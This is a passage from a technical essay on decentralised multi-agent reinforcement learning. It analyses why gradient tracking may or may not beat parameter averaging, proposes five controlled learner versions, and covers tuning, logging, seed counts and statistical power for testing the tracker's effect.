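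They also suspect that a difference between the two methods' loss functions matters. But if the agents averaged their temporal-difference errors exactly, the average gradient in DVDN (GT) would be proportional to VDN's, and such a constant factor has little effect on Adam's updates. The remaining possible explanations are the crude one-round estimates, disagreement between the agents' weights, noise in the trackers and the random actions during evaluation. The published tests don't distinguish between them.

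Adversary has only two learning agents, so their only connected network is a single link. With Metropolis weights, each agent gives the other a weight of 0.5, which makes every round of averaging exact. Slow mixing therefore can't cause a bias, and the earlier noise calculation suggests that tracking mainly adds noise here. Sharing parameters may matter more, because centralised VDN with shared parameters scored about the same as DVDN (GT), and both scored below independent learners.

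Replay may also have slowed learning in DVDN (GT), though whether it did is unknown. This kind of value learning can use data from old policies without importance weights, and the mean tracker stays correct. But the individual trackers carry some noise from earlier batches, and Adam takes smaller steps when its input is noisier.

The targets also change during training, because agents compute their errors against an older copy of the network, which DVDN (GT) replaced every 200 updates in the particle tasks. Each replacement abruptly changes every local gradient, and the trackers differ until averaging brings them back together. With two or three agents, this should take only a few rounds, far fewer than the 200 updates between replacements. Tracking helped in Spread, which used the same schedule as Tag and Adversary, so moving targets alone are unlikely to explain the worse results in those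 two tasks.

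## Testing whether tracking produced the gain

A tracked method usually differs from its baseline in more than the tracker. Its agents may communicate when the baseline's agents do not, send twice as much data, or use a better step size. Any of these could produce the gain, so each needs its own comparison.

### Five versions of one learner

Five versions of the same learner separate the possible causes:

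- In independent learning, each agent follows its own gradient and never communicates.
- Plain averaging adds one round of parameter averaging per step.
- Two-round averaging repeats that round, so agents send as many vectors as they do with tracking.
- Tracking uses one vector for the parameters and one for the tracker.
- In exact averaging, all agents hold the same parameters and follow the exact mean of their sampled gradients, as they would with a central server.

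The two agents from earlier sections illustrate what to expect. The table gives their long-run mean squared errors at $\alpha=0.1$ with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The networked versions average first. Both private optima are at 3 in the first column, and they are at 0 and 4 in the others.

| Version | Same optimum, $\sigma=1$ | Different optima, $\sigma=1$ | Different optima, $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
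| Independent learning | 0.036 | 5.04 | 8.61 |
| Plain averaging | 0.021 | 0.287 | 2.33 |
| Two-round averaging | 0.020 | 0.159 | 2.12 |
| Tracking | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| Exact averaging | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.39 |

In the middle column, adding a second round of averaging cuts plain averaging's error by almost half, so a study without that version would overstate the tracker's effect. In the last column, tracking beats two-round averaging by only 5%.

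Two-round averaging sends as much data as tracking, but takes longer when tracking needs only one round of messages per step. If agents take the gradient step before averaging, as in the version of tracking that Armacki and colleagues analyse, tracking also needs two rounds, so the two methods match in both data sent and number of rounds.

The exact-averaging version should use the same networks, inputs and samples as the others. Published central baselines often differ in at least one of these. Dai and colleagues' baseline calculates the exact policy gradient, so its lead over the networked agents comes partly from not relying on samples. Bolliger and colleagues' central critic takes in every agent's observations, and with four or five agents it took longer to converge than the decentralised versions.

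All five versions should also run in the same code, because baseline scores copied from other papers are unreliable. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. Papers reported different scores for QMIX, a popular method, on the same task, even when the task version, training time and every other stated detail matched.

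Two checks can catch programming errors before any long run. If every agent gives its neighbours zero weight, each tracker equals the agent's own gradient, so tracking should reproduce independent learning. If all agents are connected to each other with equal weights and take the gradient step before averaging, tracking should reproduce exact averaging. In each check, the two methods must start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers. Full repeatability on GPUs is often impractical, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes, so comparing the first few updates is enough.

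### Tuning each version

The best step size for plain averaging is rarely the best one for tracking. Plain averaging may need a small step to limit its bias, while tracking may need a small one to stay stable on a sparse network. Each version should get the same list of step sizes and the same number of tuning runs, and the list should be extended if the best value is at either end. Gorsane and colleagues recommend giving every baseline the same computing budget for tuning.

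The final comparison needs new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, because a setting that won on a few tuning runs probably won partly by luck, as the Tag result of Varela and colleagues suggests. They also tuned on one task per simulator and reused the settings on the other tasks. In foraging and the particle tasks, they used 2 million training steps for tuning and 5 million in the final runs. Short tuning runs favour settings that learn quickly over settings that end up better.

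### Changing heterogeneity and noise

If tracking helps by removing consensus bias, the gain should grow with heterogeneity. In a simulation where agents have private rewards, a single number $q$ can control this:

$$r_i^{(q)}=\bar r+q\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

At $q=1$ the agents get their original rewards, and at $q=0$ they all get the average. The average reward is the same for every $q$, so the team's goal does not change. Agents with separate environments can instead use their own environment for a fraction $q$ of episodes and one drawn at random from all $n$ environments for the rest, which also leaves the average objective unchanged. Both methods can change the gradient noise, so $\sigma^2$ needs measuring again at each setting.

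Larger batches should make the gain easier to see. With batches of 100 independent samples, the last column of the table above would match the middle one. The best way to test this prediction is to keep the number of updates fixed. When samples are limited, practitioners should also compare batch sizes at the same total number of samples, because larger batches then mean fewer updates.

At least one of the networks should be sparse. On a well-connected network the versions may be nearly identical whatever the heterogeneity.

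### What to log

Three quantities help to explain a result. One is the consensus error, $\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2$. Another is the trackers' distance from the true average gradient. At a checkpoint, this requires two independent large-batch estimates of the gradient at $\bar x$, called $\hat g$ and $\hat g'$. The squared distance is then approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big\langle y_i-\hat g,\;y_i-\hat g'\big\rangle.$$

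Using two batches keeps noise from inflating the result, as in the earlier estimate of heterogeneity. Individual trackers are noisy too, so it helps to average $y_i$ over a few dozen steps first. The same calculation with the local gradients $g_i$ gives a baseline. If the averaged trackers are no closer to the true gradient than the averaged local gradients, the trackers are not giving the agents useful information about the rest of the network.

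The third quantity is the return, measured both with each agent's own parameters and with the average across agents, $\bar x$. If tracking improves only the return with the agents' own parameters, averaging the parameters once after training may achieve the same result. This needs testing for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks that perform well can produce one that performs poorly.

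| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Tracking lowers consensus error but doesn't raise the return | Bias was not the obstacle |
| Exact averaging is no better than plain averaging | The network causes little error on this task |
| Tracking beats plain averaging but not two-round averaging | The gain came from extra communication |
| Tracking beats two-round averaging, and the gain fades as $q$ falls | The tracker removes bias |
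| The gain is just as large at $q=0$ | Tuning, noise or chance |
| Exact averaging helps but tracking doesn't, and the trackers are far off | Noise, slow mixing or a programming error |
| Independent learning beats exact averaging | The agents need different parameters |

These readings are only as reliable as the measured returns. An experiment that finds no gain may have been too small to detect one. Agents also reach agreement after an incorrect initialisation or a lost message, so low consensus error does not show that they agree on the right parameters.

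### How many runs

Reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs that one set of runs can appear to outperform another set from the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* reports a 2017 experiment on this, with ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds.

The learning curves from the two halves of that 2017 experiment, five runs each, differed with a p-value of 0.0016. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), two sets of five runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task also differed significantly on both of the statistical tests used.

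Suppose plain averaging earns an average return of 100, and the return has a standard deviation of 15 between runs in every version. The aim is to detect a 10% difference, or 10 points, with a probability of 80% and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs per version is about

$$N\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times15^2}{10^2}\approx35,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta$ the difference. A small correction for having to estimate $s$ raises this to 37. The spread matters a great deal:

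| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version to detect a difference of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 15 | 37 |
| 20 | 64 |

With a standard deviation of 15, five runs per version would detect the difference only about 15% of the time, and ten runs about 29%.

Using the same seeds in every version can reduce the number of runs needed, because runs that share a seed may do well or badly together. If their returns have a correlation of 0.5, 20 pairs are enough instead of 37. But small differences between versions soon lead the agents to different states, so the correlation may be close to zero, which a pilot study can check. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds for a pilot, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, a plausible underestimate from five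 runs reduces the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7.

Testing tracking against each of the other four versions at an overall false-alarm risk of 5% means using 1.25% for each comparison, which raises the number of runs needed from 37 to 52. Choosing tracking against two-round averaging as the main comparison in advance, and treating the rest as supporting evidence, avoids the extra runs. Showing that the gain changes by 10 points between low and high heterogeneity takes about 70 runs per version at each level, because that estimate combines the noise of four averages.

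### Intervals and evaluation

The most useful interval is a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions. In the example, it extends about 14 points either side of the measured difference with ten runs per version, and about 7 points with 37 runs. A measured difference of zero after ten runs per version would therefore not rule out a worthwhile gain.

Published recommendations differ partly because they address different problems. For a comparison on one task, Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two versions to have different spreads. With fewer than 20 runs, they advise against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. In their data, these intervals gave false alarms about 10% of the time with small samples, twice the intended rate. In one example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023),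 about 20 runs were also enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate average.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per task, with 95% confidence intervals. To combine tasks, they use the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, and a bootstrap that resamples runs within each task. Ten runs on each of ten tasks provide 100 scores, which gives the bootstrap more data than a single task would. But if tracking helps only on tasks with high heterogeneity, a combined score can hide that pattern.

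The choice of tasks can also decide the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of QMIX and VDN on a StarCraft benchmark. QMIX beat VDN over 14 maps, but their performance did not differ on a subset of six, a typical number for a published paper. Researchers should therefore choose their tasks before seeing any results.

Each training run counts as one observation, however many agents, episodes or checkpoints it contains. Treating five checkpoints from each of five runs as 25 independent results could make an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

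Reporting the best checkpoint's score creates another bias. If 41 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would still be, on average, about 2.2 standard errors above the true value. This favours whichever version has noisier scores. Gorsane and colleagues suggest 32 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint, then 320 for the best policy found. If those 320 episodes are new, the selection does not inflate the final score. Reporting the last checkpoint instead avoids the selection.

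### Controls in published studies

The reinforcement-learning experiments with tracking described earlier included these controls:

| Study | Independent learning | Plain averaging | Two-round averaging | Exact averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Possibly, in fully connected runs |
| Varela and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Central training with shared weights |
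| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Yes | With an entropy bonus | No | Possibly, in fully connected runs |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and Olshevsky | With one average at the end | Yes | No | No |

The ablation by Varela and colleagues has no plain-averaging version, so it cannot separate the tracker's effect from the effect of averaging the weights. Adding that version would need only a small change to the algorithm. Each agent would still average its weights but would pass Adam its own gradient instead of its tracker.

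Jiang and colleagues did include that comparison for policy gradients, which makes theirs the better test of the tracker. However, they used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every experiment instead of tuning it for each method. They also ran each method only five times, so a statistical test would reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. The untracked version also sent half as much data per step.

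More recently, Dai and colleagues varied the batch size and found that larger batches improved the return, but they did not include a tracked version. No later study appears to have run all five versions. Jiang and colleagues' published code would be a convenient starting point, since it already has tracked and untracked versions of one learner. The experiment would need a larger, sparser network than their five-agent ring, with agents that learn one common policy across separate environments.
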